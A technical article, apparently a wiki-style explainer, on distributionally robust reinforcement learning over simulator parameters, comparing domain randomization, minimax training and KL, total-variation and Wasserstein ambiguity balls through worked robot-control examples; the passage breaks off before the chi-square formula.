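# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning over simulator parameters

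## Simulators, uncertain parameters and two ways to train for them

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning over simulator parameters is a way to train a controller in simulation when nobody knows the exact physical values to use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers usually train robots this way in a simulator because physical robots are slow and easy to break. But a simulator needs a number for every mass, friction coefficient and delay, and these numbers are estimates. One remedy is to train on many random values and aim for a good average reward. Another is to train for the worst value in some range. The distributionally robust approach lies between the two and is motivated by the weaknesses of each.

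### Policies, episodes and simulator parameters

Hopper is a standard test problem in which a simulated one-legged figure, made of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, has to hop forward in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the controller reads 11 numbers about the body's posture and motion at each time step and outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which drive the three joints. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns readings into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. An episode is one run, from a starting pose until the figure falls or 1000 steps have passed.

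The return is the total reward over an episode. For Hopper the reward at each step is the forward speed, plus a bonus for staying up, minus a small penalty for large joint torques. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, write the expected return of a policy as a function of the simulator's settings too:

$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi,\xi\right]$$

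Here $s_t$ is the state of the body at step t, $a_t$ the action, r the reward and T the length of the episode. The discount factor γ is at or just below 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count slightly less. The expectation 𝔼 is the probability-weighted average over everything random, such as the starting pose or noise in the motors.

The simulator parameters, denoted ξ, are the physical quantities that a user can set. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) varied eleven of them for Hopper: the densities of the four body parts, the damping and armature of each of the three joints (armature is extra rotational inertia, such as a motor's rotor adds), and the friction of the ground. Each value of ξ specifies all eleven. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes ξ at a best guess and maximizes J over π alone.

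### What happens when the guess is off

A policy trained at one ξ can fail at nearby values. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained three Hopper policies, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9 in the simulator's units), and tested them at other masses. The policies became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one used in training, and the simulated robot fell over. Training did not discourage this because, when every episode has the same mass, a gait that depends on that exact mass scores as well as one that works across a range of masses, and scores better if it is also faster.

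A simulator never matches a physical robot exactly. Muratore and colleagues attribute this "reality gap" to physical effects the simulator leaves out, badly estimated parameters, and the approximations it makes when stepping through time. For example, simulations often underestimate friction, and a policy trained with too little friction may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

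Careful measurement does not remove the problem. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) estimated the parameters of a small racing quadcopter from flight data, trained a policy on exactly those values, and flew it three times round a figure-eight course. In simulation the policy had a return of about 81 in twelve seconds and passed 46 gates. On the real drone it had a return between 7 and 10 and passed five to seven gates.

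### Domain randomization

Domain randomization gives up the single best guess. The engineer chooses a probability distribution over ξ, that is, an assignment of probabilities to the possible values, and trains for the highest average return under it. With $p_0$ for this assumed distribution, which later analysis calls the nominal distribution, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

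where $\xi\sim p_0$ means that ξ is a random draw from $p_0$. The procedure is simple, which explains much of its popularity. Draw a ξ, run an episode with it, update the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, draw again. Muratore and colleagues report that one draw per episode is the usual practice, though without a rigorous justification. A fresh draw at every time step would make the training signal much noisier and would typically mean rebuilding the simulation each time.

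The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Nick Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors, and Muratore and colleagues credit them with arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula, and *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for vibration control in vehicles.

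The choice of $p_0$ is also still rather crude, and often starts with a hand-picked range for each parameter. *GOTT* (2026), a system for manipulating objects with robot hands, uses only uniform distributions and draws new values at every reset. Object masses run from half to three times their nominal value, friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, and actuator stiffness from half to twice its measured value. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave their baseline policies for a 100 kg humanoid link masses within 40% of nominal and a control delay of up to 10 milliseconds. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, conclude that such ranges "stay largely empirical". Better ways to get $p_0$ start from measurements of the machine.

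The objective's only information about reality is $p_0$, so an error in $p_0$ carries over to the policy. Values outside the support of $p_0$ (the set of values to which it gives any probability) have no influence on training. When Cha and colleagues widened the parameter ranges about a tenth beyond those used in training, the share of simulated runs that succeeded fell from 94.1% to 89.5%. A distribution over ξ also cannot cover an effect that the parameters don't represent. On a soft gym mat, with modified feet and extra batteries, the robot fell under every one of their randomized policies. This limit applies to every method that works through simulator parameters, including distributionally robust ones.

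Even inside the support, a high average return is a weak guarantee. Suppose some combination of low friction and high mass has probability 1%. Losing 2000 points of return there lowers a policy's average by only 20, and a gain of just over 20 points everywhere else makes up for it. Training on the average will therefore favor a policy that makes this trade.

Rajeswaran and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper. They drew its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and armature from bell-shaped distributions and tested the trained policies on a grid of parameter combinations. The policy trained for the average had a mean return of 3224 and a tenth percentile of 1354. At least a quarter of its tests scored below 2000, whereas a Hopper that keeps moving for the whole episode without falling scores roughly 2500 or more. A second policy, which spent the latter half of its training on only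 the worst tenth of the sampled episodes, had a mean of 3063 and a tenth percentile of 2848. Its mean was 5% lower than the first policy's, but its tenth percentile was more than twice as high. The comparison probably favours the second policy a little, since the grid counts extreme combinations as often as central ones and the training draws did not. Still, choosing by the mean alone would select the wrong policy for a robot that must not fall. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions alongside the average, which would at least reveal such a difference.

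### The price in precision

Widening $p_0$ is the obvious response to doubts about it, but one policy then has to control very different machines, usually without information about which one it is controlling. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off as "sacrificing accuracy for robustness". Lee (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may settle on actions that are safe under all of them, and so be overly cautious even on the nominal robot.

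The drone experiment shows the size of the effect. Ferede and colleagues randomly varied each estimated parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30%, trained a separate policy at each level, and flew all four. The returns below are averages over three flights. They also replayed each flight in the simulator.

| Randomization | Return in simulation | Return in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 |
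| 20% | 70 | 56 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 |

A little randomization greatly improves the real flights. Adding more narrows the gap between simulation and reality mostly by lowering the simulated figure, and it also slows the real drone. Each policy flew only three times, on one small aircraft, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the jump from 8 to 60 is far too large to be luck. Ferede and colleagues also gave the network the true parameter values, in simulation and with much broader randomization, and saw no clear improvement. This is puzzling, because knowing ξ should have helped if ignorance of it were the only reason for the lost speed. They suggest that longer training or a different way of feeding in the parameters might change the result.

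Narrower ranges don't always give more precise control either. Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges for their humanoid and measured the error in forward speed in simulation. The error was 0.20 m/s with the ranges they had settled on, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones. The best width was between the two extremes, and they found it by trial and error.

Lee recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. He and Xu cite an early case that supports this, a 2018 project by Jie Tan and colleagues on a four-legged robot. Randomization alone was not enough, and transfer worked only after the team improved its model of the motors.

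### Minimax training

The other classical answer dispenses with probabilities. The engineer names a set Ξ of parameter values that the policy must survive and maximizes the return at the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\pi,\xi)$$

This approach comes from robust control, a branch of control theory that, as Rajeswaran and colleagues describe it, typically assumes no distribution over the possible systems and analyses the worst case. If the real machine's ξ lies in Ξ and the simulator is otherwise right, the policy's expected return on the machine is guaranteed to be at least the minimax value. This guarantee is very useful when failure has serious consequences and nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible values of ξ.

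The minimax solution therefore depends heavily on the boundary of Ξ. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the problem is ill-defined unless the dynamics are bounded, because a search over arbitrary dynamics ends in a system that performs badly under any policy. A bound makes the problem well-posed, but the solution may still be determined by parameter values in Ξ that nobody considers plausible. Suppose one Hopper policy scores 3000 at every ordinary friction and 500 on something like wet ice, while another scores 600 everywhere. If Ξ includes wet ice, minimax training selects the second policy, whether ice appears in half of all deployments or one in a million.

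Extra parameters make this worse. Suppose the return falls steadily as each of Hopper's eleven parameters moves toward its bad end. The lowest return over a box of ranges is then at the corner where all eleven are at their bad ends. If the parameters were independent and uniform, the chance of all eleven landing in the worst tenth of their ranges would be $0.1^{11}$, or one in a hundred billion. Minimax training would optimize the policy for that corner. Real parameters are not independent, and some corners may be physically impossible. Lee worries that implausible or strongly inconsistent combinations in randomization can teach a policy the wrong behavior, though domain randomization at least gives such combinations little weight.

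According to He and Xu, training for the bad end of the range helps when the target is unknown and the consequences of failure are serious, and "wastes performance otherwise". An engineer could shrink Ξ until the worst case looked reasonable, but choosing which values to leave out is an all-or-nothing judgement of how likely they are.

### An idea from inventory management

Operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, faced the same dilemma decades before robotics. The economist Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper "A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem" considers a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Classical theory required the full probability distribution of demand, which no shopkeeper has. Scarf assumed knowledge of only the mean and the standard deviation, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that fits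 those two numbers. For a mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a unit cost of 2 and a price of 10, the shop should order 115 units. This is more than the mean, even though it plans for the worst case, because at that markup a missed sale loses more money than an unsold unit.

This is the basic idea of distributionally robust optimization, which treats the distribution itself as uncertain. It defines a set of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision whose expected result is best under the least favourable distribution in the set. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye extended the approach to cases where the mean and covariance are uncertain estimates, and other researchers built ambiguity sets from all distributions within a given distance of an estimated one. For a simulator, ξ takes the place of demand and the policy takes the place of the order.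 An ambiguity set that contains only $p_0$ gives domain randomization, while one that contains every distribution on Ξ gives minimax training, because the least favourable distribution then puts all its probability on the worst value.

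## The objective: the worst distribution within a ball

Distributionally robust training scores a policy by its average return under the least favourable distribution near the nominal one. Let D(q, p₀) measure how far a distribution q departs from the nominal distribution p₀, and let the radius r be the largest departure one wants protection against. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q:\,D(q,p_0)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

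The distributions q with D(q, p₀) ≤ r form a ball around p₀, called the ambiguity set. The inner problem is to find a fixed policy's minimum expected return over this set. This minimum is the policy's robust value, $V_r(\pi)$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey, studies the same general problem with the sign flipped, because it uses losses instead of returns. The survey also explains why researchers moved from sets like Scarf's, which fix the mean and variance, to balls. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so Scarf's set always contains some that enough data would rule out. A ball contains only distributions close to a reference distribution, and shrinking it far enough leaves only the reference.

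### Two controllers on an uncertain floor

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor whose friction is 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, and an engineer has two controllers to choose from.

| Friction | Probability under p₀ | Return, fast controller | Return, careful controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 80 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
| Average | | 86 | 76.5 |
| Worst | | 20 | 60 |

Domain randomization prefers the fast controller and minimax training prefers the careful one. To see what happens in between, take the simplest distance, total variation, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn p₀ into q. The most damaging move takes probability from the friction with the highest return and gives it to the friction with the lowest. For both controllers that means from 1.0 to 0.4. Moving an amount r costs the fast controller 80r and the careful one 20r:

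$$V_r(\text{fast})=86-80r,\qquad V_r(\text{careful})=76.5-20r\qquad (r\le 0.6)$$

At r = 0.6, no probability is left at friction 1.0. Any further probability has to come from friction 0.7, where moving it does less damage (60 and 15 per unit). At r = 0.9, all the probability is at friction 0.4.

| Radius | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 76.5 |
| 0.05 | 82 | 75.5 |
| 0.158 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
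| 0.3 | 62 | 70.5 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 64.5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 60 |

The break-even radius is about 0.158, so the fast controller is the better choice unless the engineer wants protection in case more than about 26% of floors are slippery, rather than the 10% assumed in p₀.

At every friction, the careful controller's return equals 55 plus a quarter of the fast controller's, so the same relation holds between their averages under any q. A distribution that is worst for one controller is therefore worst for the other, whatever kind of ball one uses. If the fast controller's robust value is v, the careful controller's is 55 + v/4, and the two are equal when v = 73.33. The radius at which v drops to 73.33 depends on the distance used to define the ball.

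Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, note that a distribution over environments can represent a belief or an actual random draw. For a fleet of robots on many floors, q is the real mix of floors. If that mix lies in the ball, the fleet's expected return is at least the robust value. The robust value does not bound the return of a single robot on one floor. At radius 0.1, the fast controller has a robust value of 78, but it returns 20 on a floor with friction 0.4. An engineer who has one robot and cannot tolerate a return of 20 needs the minimax objective, or a radius large enough to come close to it.

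### From the average to the worst case

A radius of zero gives domain randomization. The objective becomes minimax training once the ball is large enough that, for every policy, it contains a distribution with all its probability on that policy's worst ξ.

The minimax limit covers only the values that the ball can reach, and in the example friction could take just three values. Distributions in the usual KL ball give no probability to any ξ that p₀ excludes, however large the radius, whereas those in a Wasserstein ball can. With a continuous p₀, a KL ball only approaches the minimax limit as its radius grows.

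The limit at zero is also complicated, because the robust value need not approach the expected return under p₀ as the radius shrinks. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an example that translates easily to friction. Suppose p₀ puts all its probability on 0.7, and a policy returns 1 at exactly 0.7 and 0 everywhere else. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius allows all the probability to shift slightly, say to 0.7001, so the robust value is 1 at radius zero and 0 at every positive radius. This jump cannot occur if small changes in ξ cause only small changes in return. Real policies are rarely this extreme, though the Hopper gaits that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained at a single torso mass come close.

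The robust value of a fixed policy never rises with the radius, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. Often it is also convex in the radius, so each extra unit of radius lowers the value by no more than the one before. To prove this when D is convex in q, let q₁ and q₂ be worst distributions at radii r₁ and r₂, and consider their equal mixture. The average return under the mixture is the average of the two robust values. Because D is convex, the mixture's distance from p₀ is at most (r₁ + r₂)/2. The mixture therefore lies in the ball of that radius, and the robust value there is at most the average of the two robust values. The same argument works for any other proportions.

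Total variation, the KL divergence and the ordinary Wasserstein distance all satisfy the condition. Wasserstein distances of higher order p, which raise the distance moved to the power p before averaging, do not. For them, Zhang and colleagues' result implies only that the robust value is convex in $\rho^p$, where ρ is the radius, and not in ρ itself. For example, suppose p₀ puts all its probability on one value and the return falls with the square of the distance from that value. With p = 2, the robust value is the nominal return minus ρ², which falls faster as ρ grows.

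The slope of the curve is called the dual variable. It is the robust value lost per unit of extra radius, and for the fast controller it starts at 80. Convexity also provides a quick check on software. If a computed robust value lies above the straight line between its neighbours, and the estimated returns are accurate, the program has probably failed to find the worst distribution at that radius.

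### Three things a ball can surround

Researchers use "ball" for sets of different kinds of objects. In the objective above, the ball contains distributions of ξ, and ξ is drawn once per episode.

Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning instead puts the ball around the probability distribution of the next state given the current state and action. *DR-SAC* (2025) uses a separate KL ball for every state-action pair, so the worst distribution for one pair need not be consistent with the worst distribution for another.

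Other methods search for the worst single parameter vector in a set, such as all ξ within some distance of the best guess. This is minimax training with a ball as the set Ξ.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. A robot must move a crate down an aisle and then stop it on a mark. The floor is slippery or grippy with equal probability. A slippery floor helps in the aisle and a grippy one helps at the mark. The robot can slide, push or carry the crate. Each cell below gives the return in the aisle plus the return at the mark.

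| Plan | Slippery floor | Grippy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Slide | 60 + 0 | 0 + 140 |
| Push | 50 + 20 | 20 + 50 |
| Carry | 30 + 30 | 30 + 30 |

Let the radius be 0.3 in total variation, so that the probability of a slippery floor can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The three kinds of uncertainty then give these values:

| Plan | Worst distribution, one draw per episode | Worst law at each stage | Worst single floor |
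|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | **76** | 40 | 60 |
| Push | 70 | 52 | **70** |
| Carry | 60 | **60** | 60 |

Each column has a different winner. With one draw per episode, sliding wins because even at the worst mix a fifth of the floors are grippy, and sliding returns 140 on those. If only the worst floor counts, pushing wins because it returns 70 on both. In the middle column, each stage has its own ball, so the worst case can make the aisle mostly grippy and the mark mostly slippery. No floor with constant friction behaves like this, and carrying wins because it is the only choice unaffected.

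In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) call a model static if the dynamics stay the same for the whole episode and dynamic if they may change at every step. For policies that depend only on the current state, the two models give the same answer when the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state and action does not restrict the worst case in any other. Simulator parameters usually violate this condition. For example, the same friction coefficient applies in the aisle and at the mark, so a value that is bad in the aisle is good at the mark.

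The right kind of ball therefore depends on what is uncertain. An unknown mass stays the same throughout an episode, so a distribution of ξ describes it well. Hidden influences that the simulator leaves out can make the real dynamics appear to depend on the past. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) recommends considering an opponent whose choices may depend on the whole history in such cases. It also warns that too strong an opponent leads to policies that guard against unrealistic conditions. The middle column shows this effect for a robot on an ordinary floor.

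### Policies with memory

After the aisle, the robot knows whether the floor is slippery or grippy, but none of the three crate plans uses this information. The robot could instead slide the crate down the aisle, then carry it if the floor is slippery and keep sliding it if not. This returns 90 on a slippery floor and 140 on a grippy one, so it is never worse than sliding throughout.

Memory also reduces the drop from the average to the robust value here. Sliding throughout averages 100 under p₀ and has a robust value of 76 at radius 0.3, a loss of 24. The policy with memory averages 115 and has a robust value of 100, a loss of 15. Its return on the worst single floor is 90, compared with 70 for the best fixed plan. Memory doesn't help if the friction law can change between stages, because the aisle then gives no information about the mark.

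Sometimes a policy without memory cannot do the job at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example of a system whose state x follows

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{-1.1,\;1.1\}$$

where u is the control input. Without control the state grows by 10% per step. A controller of the form $u_t=kx_t$ makes it shrink only if |a + k| < 1. For a = 1.1 that requires k between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it requires k between 0.1 and 2.1, so no k works for both. The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the state from one step earlier, stabilizes both systems. Over two steps the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of a² = 1.21 whatever the sign of a, so the earlier state shows which way to push.

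Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a more general result. They assume a finite number of possible simulators, one of which matches reality, and bound how far the best domain-randomized policy falls short of the best policy for the real machine over an episode of H steps. If the policy has memory, the shortfall grows only about as fast as √H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If the simulators are also clearly distinguishable, it grows no faster than a power of log H. Without memory, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to H, so the loss per step stays constant.

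These bounds assume that the machine can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. This assumption fails in many of the cases where robustness matters most. For example, when a Hopper falls, its episode ends and it cannot use what it has just learned about the friction. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can again be proportional to H. Computation is another obstacle. Zouitine and colleagues note that finding the best policy for the static model is NP-hard in general when policies can use more than the current state, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

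Giving the policy information about the dynamics has helped in some experiments but not in others. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a network to infer the dynamics from recent motion and passed its estimate to the policy. In a standard control problem and on a real Franka robot arm pushing a box, these policies did better than one given only the current state. The best way to train the estimator differed between tasks. In simulations of Ferede and colleagues' racing drone, even giving the policy the true parameter values brought no clear improvement. Perhaps a policy gains from knowing ξ only when the best action differs clearly between values, as in the ±1.1 example.

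Memory also changes the effect of the radius. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) put a ball around a distribution of tasks and trained policies that adapt from experience. They argue that a larger radius makes such a policy explore more broadly, whereas a policy without memory would act more cautiously. The broader exploration slows adaptation. Because the right radius was unknown, they trained policies at several radii and chose among them by trial and error during deployment.

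Their objective also used regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on each task, instead of the return used here. A task on which every policy does badly adds little regret, but the worst distribution for return may put more weight on such tasks.

### The order of play

The objective takes the minimum over distributions after the policy is fixed, so each policy faces the distribution that is worst for it. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, describe such a problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds. This order matches engineering practice, since engineers train and freeze a policy before the robot meets its real conditions. Taking the worst q for the finished policy gives a bound that holds for every q in the ball, and it doesn't require believing that the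 world is hostile.

Reversing the order would let the engineer see q first and train for it. The result can only be equal or higher:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[J(\pi,\xi)]\;\le\;\min_{q}\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[J(\pi,\xi)]$$

When the two sides differ, the right-hand side is too optimistic as a guarantee. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows when they do with a three-state problem. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. Both states lead back to the start, and each visit to the good state gives a reward of 1. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, the ball contains every distribution over these two values, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking the action that leads to the good state then gives a discounted return of 4.74.

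A policy that always takes action 1 gets nothing if p = 0, and one that always takes action 2 gets nothing if p = 1. Deterministic policies without memory therefore have a robust value of 0 when the policy is chosen before the distribution. When the distribution is chosen first, the worst one puts equal weight on the two values of p, and either policy averages 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin at every visit gets 2.37 for both values of p, so randomizing removes the gap between the two orders. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see where the action leads, and take the right action from then on. Its value is 4.29 in either order.

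The average return is linear in q, and if the engineer may randomize among policies, it is also linear in the mixing probabilities. If the ball is convex and some technical conditions hold, a minimax theorem then shows that it makes no difference whether the policy mixture or q is chosen first. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for finitely many environments with finite states and actions and a fixed horizon, when policies may randomize and use memory. They conjecture that it generally fails for deterministic policies. Training usually ends with a single network, often run without randomness, and the theorem does not cover that case.

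Randomizing helps only if the worst-case distribution cannot depend on which action is drawn. Bäuerle and Glauner let the distribution depend on the action taken, and in their model deterministic policies are good enough. A friction coefficient fixed before the robot moves cannot depend on the action. In the friction example, the order does not matter even without randomizing, because both controllers have the same worst distribution.

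Even when the order makes no difference, computing the least favourable distribution once and then running ordinary domain randomization on it can fail to produce a robust policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a best response to that distribution need not be robust. In the three-state problem, always taking action 1 is as good as any other memoryless policy against the half-and-half distribution, yet its robust value is 0. Training therefore has to keep testing the policy against other distributions in the ball as the policy changes.

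## Balls that reweight the assumed parameters: KL, chi-square and CVaR

For several common balls, finding the worst distribution after each policy update only requires finding a single number, even when ξ is continuous. That distribution is the nominal one with its probabilities scaled up where the policy does badly and down where it does well.

The best-known ball of this kind uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio:

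$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(\xi)}{p_0(\xi)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p₀ and positive otherwise. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a divergence of δ²/2 from the original, so a radius of 0.11 allows a shift of about 0.47 standard deviations. In the Hopper experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the torso mass had a standard deviation of 1.5, so the shift would be 0.7 units of mass.

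The KL divergence has the same value whether the simulator stores a mass in kilograms, in grams or as a logarithm. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, lists this as an advantage of KL. An engineer who uses KL does not have to decide how many kilograms of mass error are as bad as a given error in friction.

### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

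Fix a policy and write J(ξ) for its expected return at ξ. For any positive number β, define a reweighted version of p₀:

$$q_\beta(\xi)=\frac{p_0(\xi)\,e^{-J(\xi)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-J(\xi)/\beta}\big]$$

Low returns get large weights, and $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $\log(q_\beta/p_0)=-J/\beta-\log Z_\beta$. Substituting this into the definition of KL(q‖q_β) and rearranging gives an identity that holds for every q with a finite divergence from p₀:

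$$\mathbb{E}_q[J]=-\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

If q lies in the ball, the middle term is at least −βr. The last term is never negative. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[J]\;\ge\;-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-J(\xi)/\beta}\big]-\beta r$$

Each β gives a lower bound on the return under every distribution in the ball. The bound is tight when β makes KL(q_β‖p₀) exactly r, because q_β itself then lies in the ball and attains it. So the robust value is the highest of these lower bounds:

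$$V_r(\pi)=\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-J(\xi)/\beta}\big]-\beta r\Big\}$$

This is the dual form of the inner problem, and the worst-case distribution is q_β at the best β. Lam uses Lagrange multipliers to derive the same result for costs instead of returns. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) states it for returns, with a ball around the distribution of the next state. Kuhn and colleagues prove a version for a family of divergences.

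β is easy to find by bisection, because the divergence of q_β from p₀ falls as β rises. β is also the dual variable, the robust value lost per unit of extra radius. As β falls from very large to very small, q_β goes from almost matching p₀ to putting nearly all its probability on the worst ξ.

The formula needs the average of exp(−J/β) to be finite. Finite episodes with bounded rewards guarantee this. If the lower tail of the returns decays more slowly than any exponential, the average is infinite for every β, and the robust value is minus infinity at any positive radius.

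### The two controllers under a KL ball

In the friction example, p₀ assigns probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to frictions of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, at which the fast controller returns 20, 80 and 100. At β = 64, the factors exp(−J/β) are 0.73, 0.29 and 0.21. Multiplying them by the probabilities and rescaling gives weights of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.44. The same calculation at other values of β gives the table below.

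| Radius r | β for the fast controller | Worst probability of friction 0.4 | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.10 | 86 | 76.5 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 0.20 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| 0.11 | 64 | 0.26 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.48 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.68 | 42.2 | 65.5 |
| 2.30 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 60 |

The break-even radius is about 0.11, compared with 0.158 for total variation, but the worst mix of floors at break-even is almost the same, with about 26% slippery. The worst distribution is therefore often easier to judge than the radius.

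The careful controller's returns vary a quarter as much as the fast controller's, so its β at break-even is 16 instead of 64. Near that point, adding 0.01 to the radius lowers the fast controller's worst-case expected return by about 0.64 points and the careful controller's by about 0.16.

The robust value reaches the minimax value at r = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, because moving all the probability to a value that had probability 0.1 gives a divergence of log(1/0.1). For a floor with a nominal probability of one in a million, the corresponding radius is 13.8. A KL ball of ordinary size therefore protects only weakly against conditions to which p₀ assigns very low probability. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one trusts the small probabilities in p₀.

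### The direction of the divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments affects which friction values the distributions in the ball can include. KL(q‖p₀) is infinite if q gives positive probability to a value that p₀ excludes, so no finite radius is large enough to include icy floors that the engineer left out of p₀.

The reverse divergence, KL(p₀‖q), averages log(p₀/q) over p₀ and so takes no account of where else q puts probability. Suppose q takes a fraction m of the probability evenly from all the frictions in p₀ and puts it on a new one, say 0.1. The ratio p₀/q is then 1/(1−m) at every old friction, and the divergence is −log(1−m). Setting this equal to the radius gives

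$$m=1-e^{-r}$$

No other q in the ball puts more probability on new values. At r = 0.11, up to 10.4% of floors could be ice.

This freedom means that someone has to decide which new frictions are possible. Kuhn and colleagues note that the robust value over such a ball depends on the set of values that q may use, not only on the support of p₀. The worst of the new frictions receives all the new probability. Moving a given probability to a friction of 0.39 uses as much of the radius as moving it to 0.01, although 0.39 is far more believable. Abdullah and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it accounts for how far apart the values are.

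The reverse ball also never quite reaches the minimax value, because q must keep some probability on every parameter value in the support of p₀. If q may use only the three listed frictions, the break-even radius is 0.088. Kuhn and colleagues call the reverse ball the likelihood ambiguity set. When p₀ comes from data, the ball contains the distributions under which those data are likely enough, which makes it useful for choosing a radius from measurements.

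### Small radii and the chi-square ball

For a small radius, Lam expands the robust value in powers of √r. In terms of returns,

$$V_r(\pi)\approx\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]-\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(J)}\,r$$

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of J from its mean. It is negative when the bad returns lie further from the mean than the good ones.

The fast controller has a variance of 564 (standard deviation 23.7). At r = 0.11 the first two terms give 74.9, the third lowers this to 73.1, and the exact value is 73.3. Using only the first two terms puts the break-even radius at 0.142, nearly a third too high. The error comes from the long lower tail, which is common when a robot can fall.

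The first two terms are exact when ξ is Gaussian and J is linear in ξ. Reweighting by exp(−J/β) then only shifts the Gaussian, by √(2r) standard deviations, and the average return falls by √(2r) of its own standard deviations.

Because of the square root, even a tiny radius lowers the value substantially. A radius of 0.01 lowers the fast controller's value by about 3.5 points, whereas a total variation radius of 0.01 lowers it by 0.8. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same square-root behaviour for all smooth divergences of this family, and *On the Distributional Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models* (2022) notes that many of them share the exact term √(2r·Var).

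For the chi-square divergence, the first two terms are exact over a whole range of radii. This divergence measures the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

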